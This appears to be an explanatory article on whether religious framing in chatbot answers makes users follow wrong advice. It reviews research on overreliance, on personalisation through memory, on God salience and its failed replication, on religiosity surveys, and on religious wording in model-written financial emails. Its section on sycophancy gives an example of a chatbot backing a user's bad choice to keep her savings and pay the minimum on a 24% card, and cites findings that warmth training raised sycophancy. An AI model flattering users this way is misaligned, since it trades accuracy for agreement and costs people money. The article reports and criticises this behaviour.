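# Religious framing and trust in AI advice: how cues about a user's faith affect reliance on wrong answers

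## Trust, reliance and the ways a chatbot learns a user's religion

Religious framing of AI advice means putting a chatbot's answer in the language, texts or values of a religion, whether or not the advice itself changes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text based on the text they receive. They can frame answers this way as soon as that text contains a sign of the user's faith. Many believers may find such answers clearer or more welcome, but the concern is that the framing might make people more likely to act on a wrong answer.

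Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a Christian and keeps the books for her church. She has $5,000 in a savings account that pays 4% a year and owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 24%, and she asks whether to pay off the card. She should. If the balance hardly changes over a year, the debt costs her about $720 in interest, while the same $3,000 in savings earns her $120. But the chatbot replies that Proverbs praises the wise for storing up provisions, that a faithful steward guards her reserves, and that she ought to leave her savings whole and make the minimum payment. If she follows this advice, she loses roughly $600 a year. The chatbot could just as easily have supported the correct advice with Proverbs, which also warns that the borrower is slave to the lender.

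Trust is a user's attitude toward a chatbot, the belief that it is competent and means well. Reliance is what she does with its advice. If she follows the advice when it is wrong, that is overreliance. The desirable pattern is calibrated trust, in which she accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, which cannot show overreliance. The woman might rate her chatbot six out of seven for competence, but that score doesn't show which answers she followed or which of them were wrong, and a chatbot that is nearly always right may deserve it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. Users who saw the system as more personalised also reported more trust in it. However, the study's behavioural outcome was how often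 people said they used the system, and somebody can consult a chatbot every day while ignoring half of what it tells them.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people in the UK decided whether a fictional city should approve a risk budget for a flood barrier. Participants read the experts' recommendation, made a decision, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher judged the assistant less competent, yet their final decisions were more likely to match its position. Competence ratings did predict reliance across the sample, but participants gave them after deciding, so they may partly have been justifying a choice already made. Between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget later rejected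 it, but the task was designed to have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether they were wrong to defer to the assistant.

### Measuring overreliance

The measure needs answers whose correctness the researcher knows in advance, some of them wrong:

overreliance = wrong answers followed / wrong answers given

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, use this definition, measuring overreliance as the probability that someone follows an answer given that it is incorrect. They subtract this from the probability of following a correct answer to get a score for calibrated trust. Someone who follows every right answer and no wrong one scores 100 points. A score of zero means that people are equally likely to follow right and wrong answers, and a negative score means that they follow wrong answers more often. They preferred decisions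 to ratings partly because action is what matters in health care, and partly because earlier research had found that people in similar settings tend to give interviewers agreeable answers.

A hypothetical example shows why the two probabilities must be kept separate. A chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, once in neutral wording and once in wording that mirrors the user's religious values.

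| Wording | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 40 points |
| Mirrored | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 20 points |

Acceptance rises in both columns. The user benefits from accepting twelve more right answers but is harmed by accepting seven more wrong ones. A study that pooled the columns would show only that acceptance rose from 72 answers to 91, and might well report that as a success.

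Counting good decisions does not help either. With neutral wording the user makes 76 of them (64 right answers followed, 12 wrong ones refused), and with mirrored wording 81. The mirrored chatbot scores higher because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, and because the count weights ignoring good advice and following bad advice equally. That may be fair in the credit card case, but not for a drug dose. On these figures, the mirrored wording does more harm than good once following a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as missing a right one, or, if the two are equally harmful, once more than 30% of the answers are wrong. Dividing by the number of wrong answers keeps the measure independent of how often a particular chatbot errs.

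Wadhwa and colleagues showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of chatbot replies, half of them incorrect, and asked whether they would follow each piece of advice. The bots gave the same information and differed only in name, picture and phrasing. On routine questions with clear answers, the workers followed 90% of the wrong advice when the bot told it as a fellow health worker's story, and 9.1% when the bot spoke for the health department. They followed 75% of the peer bot's correct advice, which gave it a calibrated trust score of minus 15 (75 minus 90). They also liked that bot best by a wide margin. The samples were tiny, since the percentages work out to 18 of 20 wrong answers followed and 1 of 11. The workers also only said what they would do, and neither voice was religious. But the result shows that a change of voice alone can go with a large difference in overreliance,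 and that choosing a bot by the workers' preference would have meant choosing the worst one.

### How the cue enters

To frame anything religiously, a chatbot needs an identity cue, meaning any sign of who the user is that the model can use. The plainest cue is a direct statement in the conversation, which later replies in the same chat can draw on. Google notes that even if a user switches off personalisation halfway through a chat with Gemini, the model can still use the earlier part of the conversation as context.

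Custom instructions, which the user writes once, carry a cue about the user's faith from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as a way to tell the chatbot what it should know about the user and how the user prefers it to respond. Someone who writes "I am a Catholic, please answer with that in mind" has asked for religious framing, unlike someone whose faith came up once in a question about a funeral.

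A chatbot's memory might bring a user's faith into later conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic handle this differently. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, but Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists religious beliefs among the topics that Claude does not store unless the user opts in. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves such information. Searching old chats is a separate feature, available on paid plans, and the restrictions Anthropic lists for it do not mention religion. Claude can presumably still find an old conversation about faith when the user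 asks it to look back.

Meta AI can save relevant details automatically, though Meta says, without listing the topics, that the user may have to ask explicitly for some. Meta also personalises conversations using profile information and interests drawn from activity on its apps. Meta (2025) has said that it does not use conversations with its AI about religious views to show people advertisements, but this statement does not address whether those conversations affect the AI's answers.

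With a user's permission, Google's Personal Intelligence connects Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search and Maps. Google has been releasing it gradually to paying Gemini users in the US. A weekly calendar entry for Mass or a search for halal butchers would be a cue to the user's faith. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data, and gives health as the example.

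A model can also infer a user's faith without memory, from words such as "inshallah" or "my bishop", or from a question about tithing on a bonus. These inferences can be wrong. For example, a hospital nurse who asks about insulin during Ramadan may be asking on behalf of a patient. This route is hard to notice because the user never gave the chatbot a statement about their faith that they could check or delete.

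Finally, the cue can come from the operator, the business or group that builds a product on top of a model. An operator can write a system message, an instruction placed before the user's words, that makes the chatbot speak as a scripture companion or an imam's assistant. OpenAI points developers to system messages for an effect similar to custom instructions. Every user of the product then gets the religious voice, believer or not. But most people who open a scripture app have presumably chosen that voice, so comparing them with users of a general chatbot would mix the effect of the framing with differences between the people.

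Users cannot always tell that any of this has happened. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal context under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. The woman with the credit card might think the verse from Proverbs reflects the chatbot's independent view of her problem, when the chatbot used it because of a remark she made in March.

### Personalisation and its neighbours

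A model can use a cue about a user's religion in several ways, and people often cite studies of one use as evidence about another. The answers below all respond to the woman's question about her card, after she has added that she would rather not touch her savings.

| Term | What it means | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Fitting the answer to what the chatbot knows about the user | "Pay off the $3,000. You will still have $2,000 in savings, and you can keep up your monthly tithe." |
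| Contextualisation | Explaining the same content through the user's background | "Think of the church accounts. You wouldn't let a bill grow at 24% so that the roof fund could earn 4%. Pay it off." |
| Value mirroring | Expressing the user's own values or beliefs back to her | "What we have is God's, and we are only its stewards. Pay the card off." |
| Warmth | A friendly, praising or empathetic tone | "What a thoughtful question, and well done for facing it! Pay the card off." |
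| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy | "You're right to leave your savings alone. The minimum payment is fine." |

Only the sycophantic answer is wrong by definition. The others are ways of delivering an answer, which may be true or false. The woman's faith can therefore do harm by leading the model to give a worse answer, or by making her more likely to accept an answer that hasn't changed. An experiment that lets a chatbot talk freely will mix these two effects, so Wadhwa and colleagues used fixed mock-ups.

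Contextualisation is a kind of personalisation. Yazan and colleagues take the term from an older classification of tailored messages, which also includes addressing people by name and telling them that a message was made for them. Their assistant told participants it would use their background to explain things, then drew analogies from their jobs, studies or hobbies. It never agreed with anyone's opinions, and they suggest this may be why contextualising the answers did not raise trust. If so, the null result is weak evidence about the effect of mirroring a user's values, which is much closer to what a religious answer does when it affirms the user's creed.

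The categories also overlap in practice. Participants in the same experiment rated a neutral assistant as warmer when it referred to their background, although nobody had told it to be warm. Yazan and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to show surface signs of warmth made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Four claims about faith and AI advice

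People who worry about religious users and chatbots tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that religious people trust AI more than others do. Surveys can test this without showing anyone a chatbot's answers, by comparing people's trust in AI with their religiosity, which is how religious they are by self-description or by habits such as prayer and attendance at services. Even a strong correlation would leave open whether religion caused the trust, since age, education and country vary along with faith.

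The claim that reminders of God raise trust in AI is a separate one. Psychologists use the term "God salience" for having God in mind when making a decision, and they usually produce it with a writing task. The AI in such an experiment need not mention religion. The result also need not correlate with religiosity, because a devout person may think of God no more than an atheist does during a routine task such as filling in a tax form.

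To test the claim that people trust answers more when the wording matches their faith, a researcher would give believers the same advice with and without the language of their own religion and compare the ratings. Higher ratings for the religious version would not show that believers had judged poorly, because they might still reject that version whenever it was false.

The fourth claim, the only one about overreliance, is that people follow wrong answers more often when the wording matches their faith. Testing it requires varying both the religious framing and the correctness of the answers, and recording what people decide. No experiment appears to have done that. The other three claims can make the fourth more plausible but cannot establish it, and it could be true even if they were false. For example, religious users might start out more suspicious of chatbots than other people, yet accept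 20% of wrong answers in neutral wording and 50% in wording that matches their faith.

The responses of health workers in Rajasthan are a reason to be careful about predicting whether religious framing raises or lowers reliance. The workers tended to accept advice easily when it came as a peer's story, but the stiff official voice made several of them stop and compare the advice with their training. A chatbot can likewise use religious language in the style of a friend from the congregation or of a formal ruling. A believer who knows the texts well might catch an error in the ruling that she would have let pass in the friendly version.

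## Whether religious people trust AI advice more

A verse from Proverbs in a chatbot's answer also reminds the reader of God. If thinking about God made people more willing to take a machine's advice, religious framing could make them more likely to accept an answer, whatever the verse said. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported such an effect across eight experiments with 2,462 participants. Another team repeated five of the experiments and found almost no effect. Surveys have given conflicting results on the separate question of whether religious people trust AI more than others do.

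### Reminders of God

Karataş and Cutright prompted some participants to think about God and compared their choices with those of other participants. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes subtler cues used in other experiments. People in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music evocative of God or secular music, and the researchers also compared people by how close they were to a place of worship. The choices ranged from films and food to mutual funds, dental procedures and romantic partners. Participants with God in mind relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider AI recommendations, but they did not come to prefer AI. Cutright, who teaches marketing at Fuqua, said that people's usual preference for humans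 weakened to something "closer to 50/50" in many situations.

The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. They then trust human advisers less, so AI looks better by comparison. Studies 3 and 4 supported this explanation. Study 5 tested a rival explanation, that people associate God with AI because both seem mysterious, and found no support for it.

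If this account is right, it might also lead to overreliance, because users may trust their own judgement less, as it is human too. The woman with the credit card might feel small after reading a line of scripture, doubt her own arithmetic, and accept the chatbot's bad advice. This is an extrapolation, because Karataş and Cutright compared human recommenders with AI ones, and their results concern whose recommendation people would consider, not whether they could tell a good one from a bad one.

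They also analysed data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, some of whom had used robo-advisers, which are automated services that choose investments. They report that the results support the findings of the experiments. The sample is very large, but the people surveyed were not assigned to think about God, so the data show at most that religion and the use of robo-advisers are correlated.

### The failed replication

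Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that had run online, following the original procedures closely. None showed an effect statistically different from zero. An entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for Studies 1, 2a, 2b and 3. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. If half of all participants chose the AI, an r of 0.03 would mean that about 51.5% of those who had thought about God chose it, against 48.5% of the others.

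Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, pointed to two moderators (conditions that change the strength of an effect): how well participants had followed the instructions meant to bring God to mind, and what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible. Someone taking a paid online survey may type a few words about God and move on, without thinking about God enough to affect their choices. Attitudes toward AI may also have changed between the two sets of experiments, since ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. If people in the later samples were less averse to AI advice, thinking about God would have had less aversion to reduce.

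But both explanations need a new test. Adherence is especially hard to test because researchers can observe it only after they have assigned people to groups. If they drop everyone who wrote carelessly about God, those who remain in that group may be more devout or more conscientious than the control group, and the comparison is no longer random. For a fair test, researchers would need to set a rule for adherence in advance, apply it to both groups, and measure attitudes to AI before the writing task. Even if adherence explains the failure, an effect that appears only when people write diligently about God is a poor guide to what happens when a verse appears in a chat about credit cards.

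Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran a small independent check in a Japanese preprint, *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*. They asked participants to write about God or about their daily activities, then measured their sense of smallness, their views of human imperfection, their ratings of AI-generated art and their investment decisions. One study had 168 participants from three religious groups and the other had 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made people feel smaller in both studies, but it did not change their views of human imperfection or their preferences about AI. The results therefore support only the first step of Karataş and Cutright's explanation. With samples this small, the studies could easily have missed a modest effect, so they are weak evidence against one.

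Moore and colleagues left three of the original experiments out of their replication. The dental clinic experiment must be one of them, since it did not take place online. It was also the most lifelike, as the people in the waiting room had presumably come for treatment. FORRT lists no other replication. Moore and colleagues could not say why the online effects failed to appear, and they concluded only that the evidence was less compelling than the original paper had suggested. That conclusion is fair, and it means it is not safe to assume that mentioning God makes people trust AI advice. The failed replication doesn't settle whether religious framing works in some other way. In the online experiments, a separate task prompted people to think about God, whereas a chatbot that quotes scripture brings God into the advice itself, which can also signal shared values or give the answer the authority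 of the text.

### Religious practice and moral advice

The best evidence on religious people's use of chatbots for advice comes from Zheng, Law and colleagues' *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, and preregistered both studies by publicly filing their hypotheses in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

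Religious people might be expected to avoid AI advice, since the Vatican has cautioned against putting artefacts in God's place and other research had found that people in general dislike machines making moral decisions. But Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, and they note that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides or deities. These figures show that people use such chatbots, but not whether religious people are overrepresented among their users.

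Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 for never to 7 for once a day or more. On the same scale, they rated how often they prayed and how often they attended religious services, and the average of these two ratings was their religious behaviour score. The score correlated with seeking moral advice from chatbots at r = 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought that advice. The correlations were weaker, at 0.21 and 0.27, when participants instead rated how religious they considered themselves. Two pilot studies also found a positive link.

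After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and political orientation, Zheng and colleagues still found that each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking in both studies. On that estimate, someone who prays and attends services every day would score 1.8 points higher on the seven-point advice-seeking scale than someone who does neither.

To explain the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots for moral advice, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third, called a mediator. One mediator was a general habit of seeking moral advice, measured as how often, on average, people consulted 13 sources other than chatbots, explicitly religious sources and themselves. In the first study, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with 0.256 more points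 of general advice-seeking. Among people with the same religious behaviour and the same scores on the other mediators, each extra point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 more points of asking chatbots. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, the part of the link that runs through the general habit.

The same calculation for the other routes gives the figures below. The percentages are shares of the whole link.

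| Route from religious behaviour to asking chatbots | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General habit of seeking moral advice | 0.226 (72%) | 0.162 (45%) |
| Seeing chatbots as moral authorities | 0.067 (21%) | 0.081 (23%) |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Seeing chatbots as humanlike | – | 0.010 |
| Deference to authority | – | −0.006 |
| Left unexplained | 0.026 (8%) | 0.106 (30%) |
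| Whole link | 0.316 | 0.357 |

The general habit accounted for most of the link in the first study and a little under half of it in the second. So the typical devout participant who asked a chatbot whether to forgive a debt probably also asked friends, relatives and other sources. In the second study, the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots was stronger among people with better access to other sources of moral advice. If believers turned to chatbots for lack of anyone else to ask, it should have been weaker. But this interaction did not appear when Zheng and colleagues used self-rated religiosity instead of religious behaviour, so it may be due to chance.

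The estimated size of the general route may also be inflated. Participants answered the questions about prayer, advice from other sources and advice from chatbots on the same seven-point frequency scale. Some people tick high numbers on every question of this type, and that alone would produce a link between all three. The 13 sources also included digital platforms, and consulting those for moral advice is already similar to consulting a chatbot.

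Deference to authority and belief in objective morality did poorly as explanations of the link. Religious participants scored much higher on deference to authority, which religion may teach and which might lead believers to accept AI as an authority. Tested alone, deference appeared to account for nearly a third of the link, but it accounted for none once the model included the other routes. Belief in objective morality did not explain the link even when tested alone. Zheng and colleagues had reasoned that people who think moral truths are objective might care less about who or what delivers them, and they cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 61% of highly religious Americans held this view of morality. More religious participants did hold it more strongly, but it did not predict whether they asked chatbots for advice.

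### From asking to trusting

The route through perceived authority matters most for trust in wrong answers, but it has weaker evidence than the other main route. In the first study, more religious participants were more likely to agree that chatbots are "trusted authorities for giving accurate moral advice", even after adjusting for demographics (0.20 points of agreement per point of religious behaviour, p < 0.001). They also rated chatbots as better at giving such advice. In the second study, the link between religiousness and perceived authority fell to 0.07 after adjustment and was not statistically significant (p = 0.178).

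The mediation figures in the table do not reflect that drop because their first steps match the unadjusted regressions. The indirect effect of 0.081 through authority in the second study therefore includes any contribution from age, education, income, status and politics. Using the adjusted figure for the first step would reduce it to roughly 0.04, and adjusting the second step could change it further.

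The second study does not rule out a link. Its adjusted estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.18, which overlaps with the first study's interval of 0.10 to 0.30. Zheng and colleagues had also dropped the word "accurate" from the question because they thought the new wording better reflected advice-seeking. The original wording is more useful for studying overreliance because it concerns correctness. One positive result with that wording and one inconclusive result without it at most suggest a link.

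Both studies measured everything at a single time, so they cannot establish what causes what. Some people may pray, consult their friends and ask chatbots because they are preoccupied with moral questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the design rules out causal conclusions, but their closing claim that believers are receptive "not despite their religiosity, but because of it" is causal.

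Causation could also run from AI to religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people were assigned to read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and reading about AI reduced religious conviction. But this effect would tend to make heavy AI users less religious, the opposite of the pattern in the two surveys. If the effect lasts, the positive link may be stronger than the surveys suggest.

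Asking for advice is different from following it, and Zheng and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether people follow it. Their main result could even be reassuring, because a person who consults many sources may be harder to mislead than one who asks only a chatbot, provided that he compares the answers and doesn't just pick the one he likes. If a man asks a chatbot, his sister and his priest whether he may lie to his dying father about a family quarrel, he has two chances to find out that the chatbot's answer is bad. The habit of seeking advice widely is therefore little evidence for or against overreliance. Seeing AI as a moral authority is a more obvious risk, but that part of the explanation has weaker support.

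### Religious people with negative views of AI

*God or the Machine? (2026)*, in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, reports two surveys that link higher religiosity to negative attitudes toward AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how far they saw AI as a threat, and looked at three possible reasons: position on moral progressivism, belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to "playing God". The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help explain the link.

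Kozak and Fel (2024), in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, surveyed 2,098 students in Poland and the UK in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that those who practised a religion trusted AI more on average. They added up students' answers about six uses of AI, including replacing doctors, making financial transactions and looking after children, to get a trust score from 6 to 30. Students who did not practise a religion averaged 11.7, those who practised irregularly 13.8, and those who practised regularly 14.2. Religious practice still predicted trust in a model that included nationality, gender, year of study and place of study.

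The differences are modest, and religious practice accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. The midpoint of the scale is 18, so even the regularly practising students were on average unwilling to hand these tasks to AI, though they distrusted it less than the other students did.

The earlier work that Kozak and Fel review is just as mixed. In one study, religious people more often reported intense anger or fear about AI, but in another, members of historically dominant Christian churches were less anxious about it if they were more religious. Fel and Kozak (2025) later reported that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers' feelings were the most intense and varied.

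### Can the results be reconciled?

The main surveys differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Survey | Participants | What it measured | Link with religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 695 US adults | Asking chatbots for moral advice | Positive |
| Kozak and Fel | 2,098 students in Poland and the UK | Trusting AI with six practical tasks | Positive |
| *God or the Machine?*, Study 1 | 1,021 adults in Chile | Anxiety about AI | More anxiety |
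| *God or the Machine?*, Study 2 | 411 religious US adults | Seeing AI as a threat | More threat |

The difference between attitudes and use probably explains some of the disagreement. Someone can believe that AI threatens human dignity and still ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague. But this cannot explain all of it, because Zheng and colleagues also measured attitudes. In their first study, people who were more religious thought chatbots were better and more authoritative moral advisers. Kozak and Fel measured only attitudes and also found a positive link.

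Kozak and Fel asked students about machines taking over human work, including medicine, law and childcare, and those who practised a religion were more willing to accept it. This is evidence against the idea that religious people might welcome moral advice from AI but dislike the thought of it replacing people at work.

A more promising distinction is between trusting AI and seeing it as a threat. Someone who sees AI as a threat must think it is powerful, and may therefore also expect its answers to be good, so the same believer could score high on both trust and threat. None of these surveys appears to have asked the same people about both, which would be an easy way to test this.

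The choice of comparison group may also matter. *God or the Machine?* compared more devout Americans with less devout ones, and its American sample contained only religious people. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 187 of the 695 participants were atheists or agnostics. If non-believers almost never ask chatbots for moral advice, occasional churchgoers often do, and the very devout do so a little less than occasional churchgoers, the overall correlation could be positive even though the correlation among believers was negative. The student survey hints at a similar pattern. Its trust score was 2.1 points higher among students who practised irregularly than among those who never practised, but only another 0.4 points higher among those who practised regularly. Zheng and colleagues have posted their data online, so anyone could check whether the link holds without the atheists and agnostics.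 The comparison group cannot be the whole explanation either, because the link was still negative in the Chilean sample, which was nationally representative and presumably included non-believers.

This evidence does not justify designing a chatbot on the assumption that religious users trust it more or less than other users do. The best-supported finding is that people in the US who pray and attend services more often also report asking chatbots for moral advice more often, mostly because they ask for moral advice more often in general. Asking more often would expose them to more wrong answers even if they are no more trusting than anyone else.

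### Beyond American Christians

Most evidence on asking chatbots for moral advice comes from a country where most religious people are Christian. Christians made up 58% of the first sample in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* and 57% of the second. The two samples together included eight Muslims, eight Jews, seven Hindus and six Buddhists, far too few to draw conclusions about any of these groups. Zheng and colleagues warn that the link may differ between religious traditions and between countries at different stages of adopting AI.

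In the European student data, the 277 non-Christian believers had a higher average trust score than Christians (14.1 against 12.6). But this group combines every faith other than Christianity, and its higher score may partly reflect nationality. Students who were neither Polish nor British had the highest scores of any nationality group, at 15.9.

Of the experiments covered here, only the Japanese ones looked closely at a non-Christian tradition. They suggest that effects could differ across traditions in kind as well as size. Participants with stronger animistic tendencies, who are more inclined to see spirit in the natural world, differed in how small they felt and how readily they accepted human imperfection. Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that people who see the divine as intimate and nearly equal to them, instead of absolute, may respond differently to thinking about it. If so, the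 contrast between a perfect God and fallible humans that Karataş and Cutright's explanation relies on may not apply to Shinto believers at all.

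## How a model's answer changes when it knows the user's religion

If a chatbot has been told that the woman with the credit card is a Christian, its answer could change in wording or substance. It might still recommend paying off the $3,000 but call this good stewardship, or it might recommend keeping her savings and making the minimum payment. Researchers have shown directly that naming a religion in a prompt changes a model's wording. The evidence on substance is less direct, and much of it comes from studies of how models respond to users' opinions in general.

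### Religious wording in financial advice

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from a working paper, *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or taking out life insurance. The control prompts gave neither person a religion, and the others described the adviser, the client or both as Christian, Muslim or Hindu. That made 16 pairings, and 48 prompts across the three decisions. Three researchers each ran every prompt on all three models, which produced 432 emails.

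The researchers coded all the emails separately, using rules they had agreed on, then met to settle their differences. They counted an email as explicitly biased if it used religious terms such as "halal", "stewardship" or "dharma", or quoted scripture. Subtler phrases, such as planting seeds and growing blessings, counted as implicit bias. They also recorded whether the email invoked the adviser's religion, the client's or one they shared.

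"Bias" is a strong word for some of these results, because the coding would count an email that mentions halal funds to a Muslim client as biased even though the client may be glad to hear about them. The results are easier to interpret as a measure of how often religious language appeared.

| Model | No religious language | Implicit | Explicit | No religious language, control emails excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
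| ChatGPT | 15% | 12% | 73% | about 9% |
| Gemini | 13% | 4% | 83% | about 7% |
| Grok | 18% | 10% | 72% | about 13% |

Khan and colleagues' main finding is that only 12–18% of emails were unbiased, depending on the model and the decision. That range includes the control emails, none of which contained religious language. In the last column, which excludes the controls, only about one in ten emails had no religious language when the prompt named a religion.

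The differences between models were small. On a scale where no bias scores 0, implicit bias 1 and explicit bias 2, Gemini scored 0.16 points higher than Grok, while ChatGPT and Grok were statistically indistinguishable. Khan and colleagues describe Gemini as showing about 17.4% more bias than Grok, but Grok's average score was about 1.54, so the increase is closer to 10%. The difference between Gemini and Grok was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of six versions of the analysis.

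The type of decision made even less difference. About 18% of the emails about stocks contained no religious language, compared with 12.5% of those about life insurance. With 144 emails on each topic, the gap was roughly eight emails, and it was not significant in five of the six analyses.

In an email from a Muslim adviser to a Muslim client, ChatGPT wrote that "planning for the future is part of fulfilling our duty to family and community". When both were Hindu, it connected buying a house with Grihastha, the householder stage of life in Hindu tradition. When only the client was Muslim, Grok suggested that "Sharia-compliant investment options may bring peace of mind". Khan and colleagues counted 90 emails with religious greetings and 58 that quoted or referred to scripture.

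The models also assigned a religion to clients when the prompt hadn't mentioned one. When a religious adviser wrote to a client of unstated religion, the adviser's faith appeared in 21 of 27 scenarios. The paper sometimes calls these clients non-religious, but the prompts didn't specify their beliefs. A business that has a chatbot speak as a Christian financial coach could see the same effect.

However, the prompts may exaggerate how readily a chatbot uses religion in ordinary conversation. The adviser's or client's faith was the only personal detail in the prompt, so the models could reasonably treat it as an instruction to write a religious email. A user's faith is a much weaker hint when it is one of fifty facts in a chatbot's memory. The models were also writing emails for someone else to send, not answering a believer's question. The researchers used the free versions available in mid-2025,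 which the companies have since replaced.

The study also could not show whether religion changes what a model recommends, because every prompt fixed the recommendation by asking for an email about the *importance* of a purchase. Khan and colleagues explicitly excluded bias in the substance of advice from the study. No clients read the emails, so the results do not show whether anyone would have trusted them more or followed them.

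### Where wording starts to affect substance

Even when a model's recommendation stays the same, its wording can be hard to separate from its substance. In a second analysis, Khan and colleagues sorted the emails by theme, using ChatGPT to help code them. They counted technical financial language 47 times for stocks and 48 times for houses, but only 11 times for insurance. Religious framing was about equally common in all three. A client who reads that life insurance fulfils a sacred duty, but nothing about the premium or the length of the policy, has less information with which to check the advice.

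The emails' tone also varied with the client's religion. They more often used deferential phrases such as "you may wish to consider" with Muslim and Hindu clients, and more often told Christians and clients whose religion was not stated what they "should" do. Khan and colleagues attribute this to cultural scripts the models learned in training. If readers take "should" as a sign of confidence, the same recommendation could seem more certain to a Christian than to a Hindu, but the researchers did not test this.

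Religious framing can also narrow the options a model offers. Khan and colleagues say that models tended to leave conventional investments out of their advice to Muslim clients, some of whom may not want to restrict themselves to Sharia-compliant ones. They mention this in their discussion without giving a count, so it is unclear how often it happened. Leaving out suitable investments changes the advice, even if everything the model says is true.

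According to an opinion column in The Blaze (2026), the researcher Tim Hwang gave a model the words "As a Christian" and found that one internal component responded the same way whether the question was about lying or about a sofa. The component made religious words more likely, along with absolute words such as "always" and "never". If this is right, stating a faith could make answers sound more certain as well as more religious, which might increase overreliance. But the column names no model and gives no figures, so this is a hypothesis to test and not yet evidence about chatbots in general.

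### When nobody mentions religion

The control emails suggest that models rarely bring up religion unprompted, and researchers studying everyday moral questions have found the same. In May 2026, the Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, a group led by Brigham Young University (BYU), released the first parts of its AllFaith Benchmark. According to Fox 13's *Is AI biased against religions?*, the benchmark includes hundreds of ethical questions taken from ChatGPT transcripts and contributed by members of faith communities. The researchers used it to test 14 models, including flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

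The questions are not explicitly about religion. David Wingate, the BYU computer scientist who leads the academic work, gave an example in an interview with Sinai and Synapses. A software entrepreneur says his career is going well but he feels empty, and asks how to find more meaning in life. A religious answer is one of many possible responses.

The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans about what they would expect in answers to such questions. Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026) reports that most people expected religious perspectives, but nearly all the models provided no religious content. Wingate said the models encouraged users to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader" (quoted in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, 2026).

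Whether this omission is a fault depends on what the user wants. People may expect an answer to mention religion without wanting it to, and an average across Americans is weak evidence about a particular user who has given no sign of faith. The entrepreneur might be an atheist who would find a suggestion to pray presumptuous. The consortium's researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant, not to mention it in every answer, and this is harder to do without knowing who is asking.

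The failure to suggest clergy is a clearer problem. If a chatbot suggests only friends and therapists, a rabbi or priest is a little less likely to catch its mistakes. The chatbot could point a user to a local congregation without speaking in a religious voice.

These findings are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues. Models seem to give secular answers by default and to use a lot of religious language once a prompt names a faith. No one appears to have run the AllFaith questions both with and without a stated religion, which would show how much the answers change.

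### Advice about changing religion

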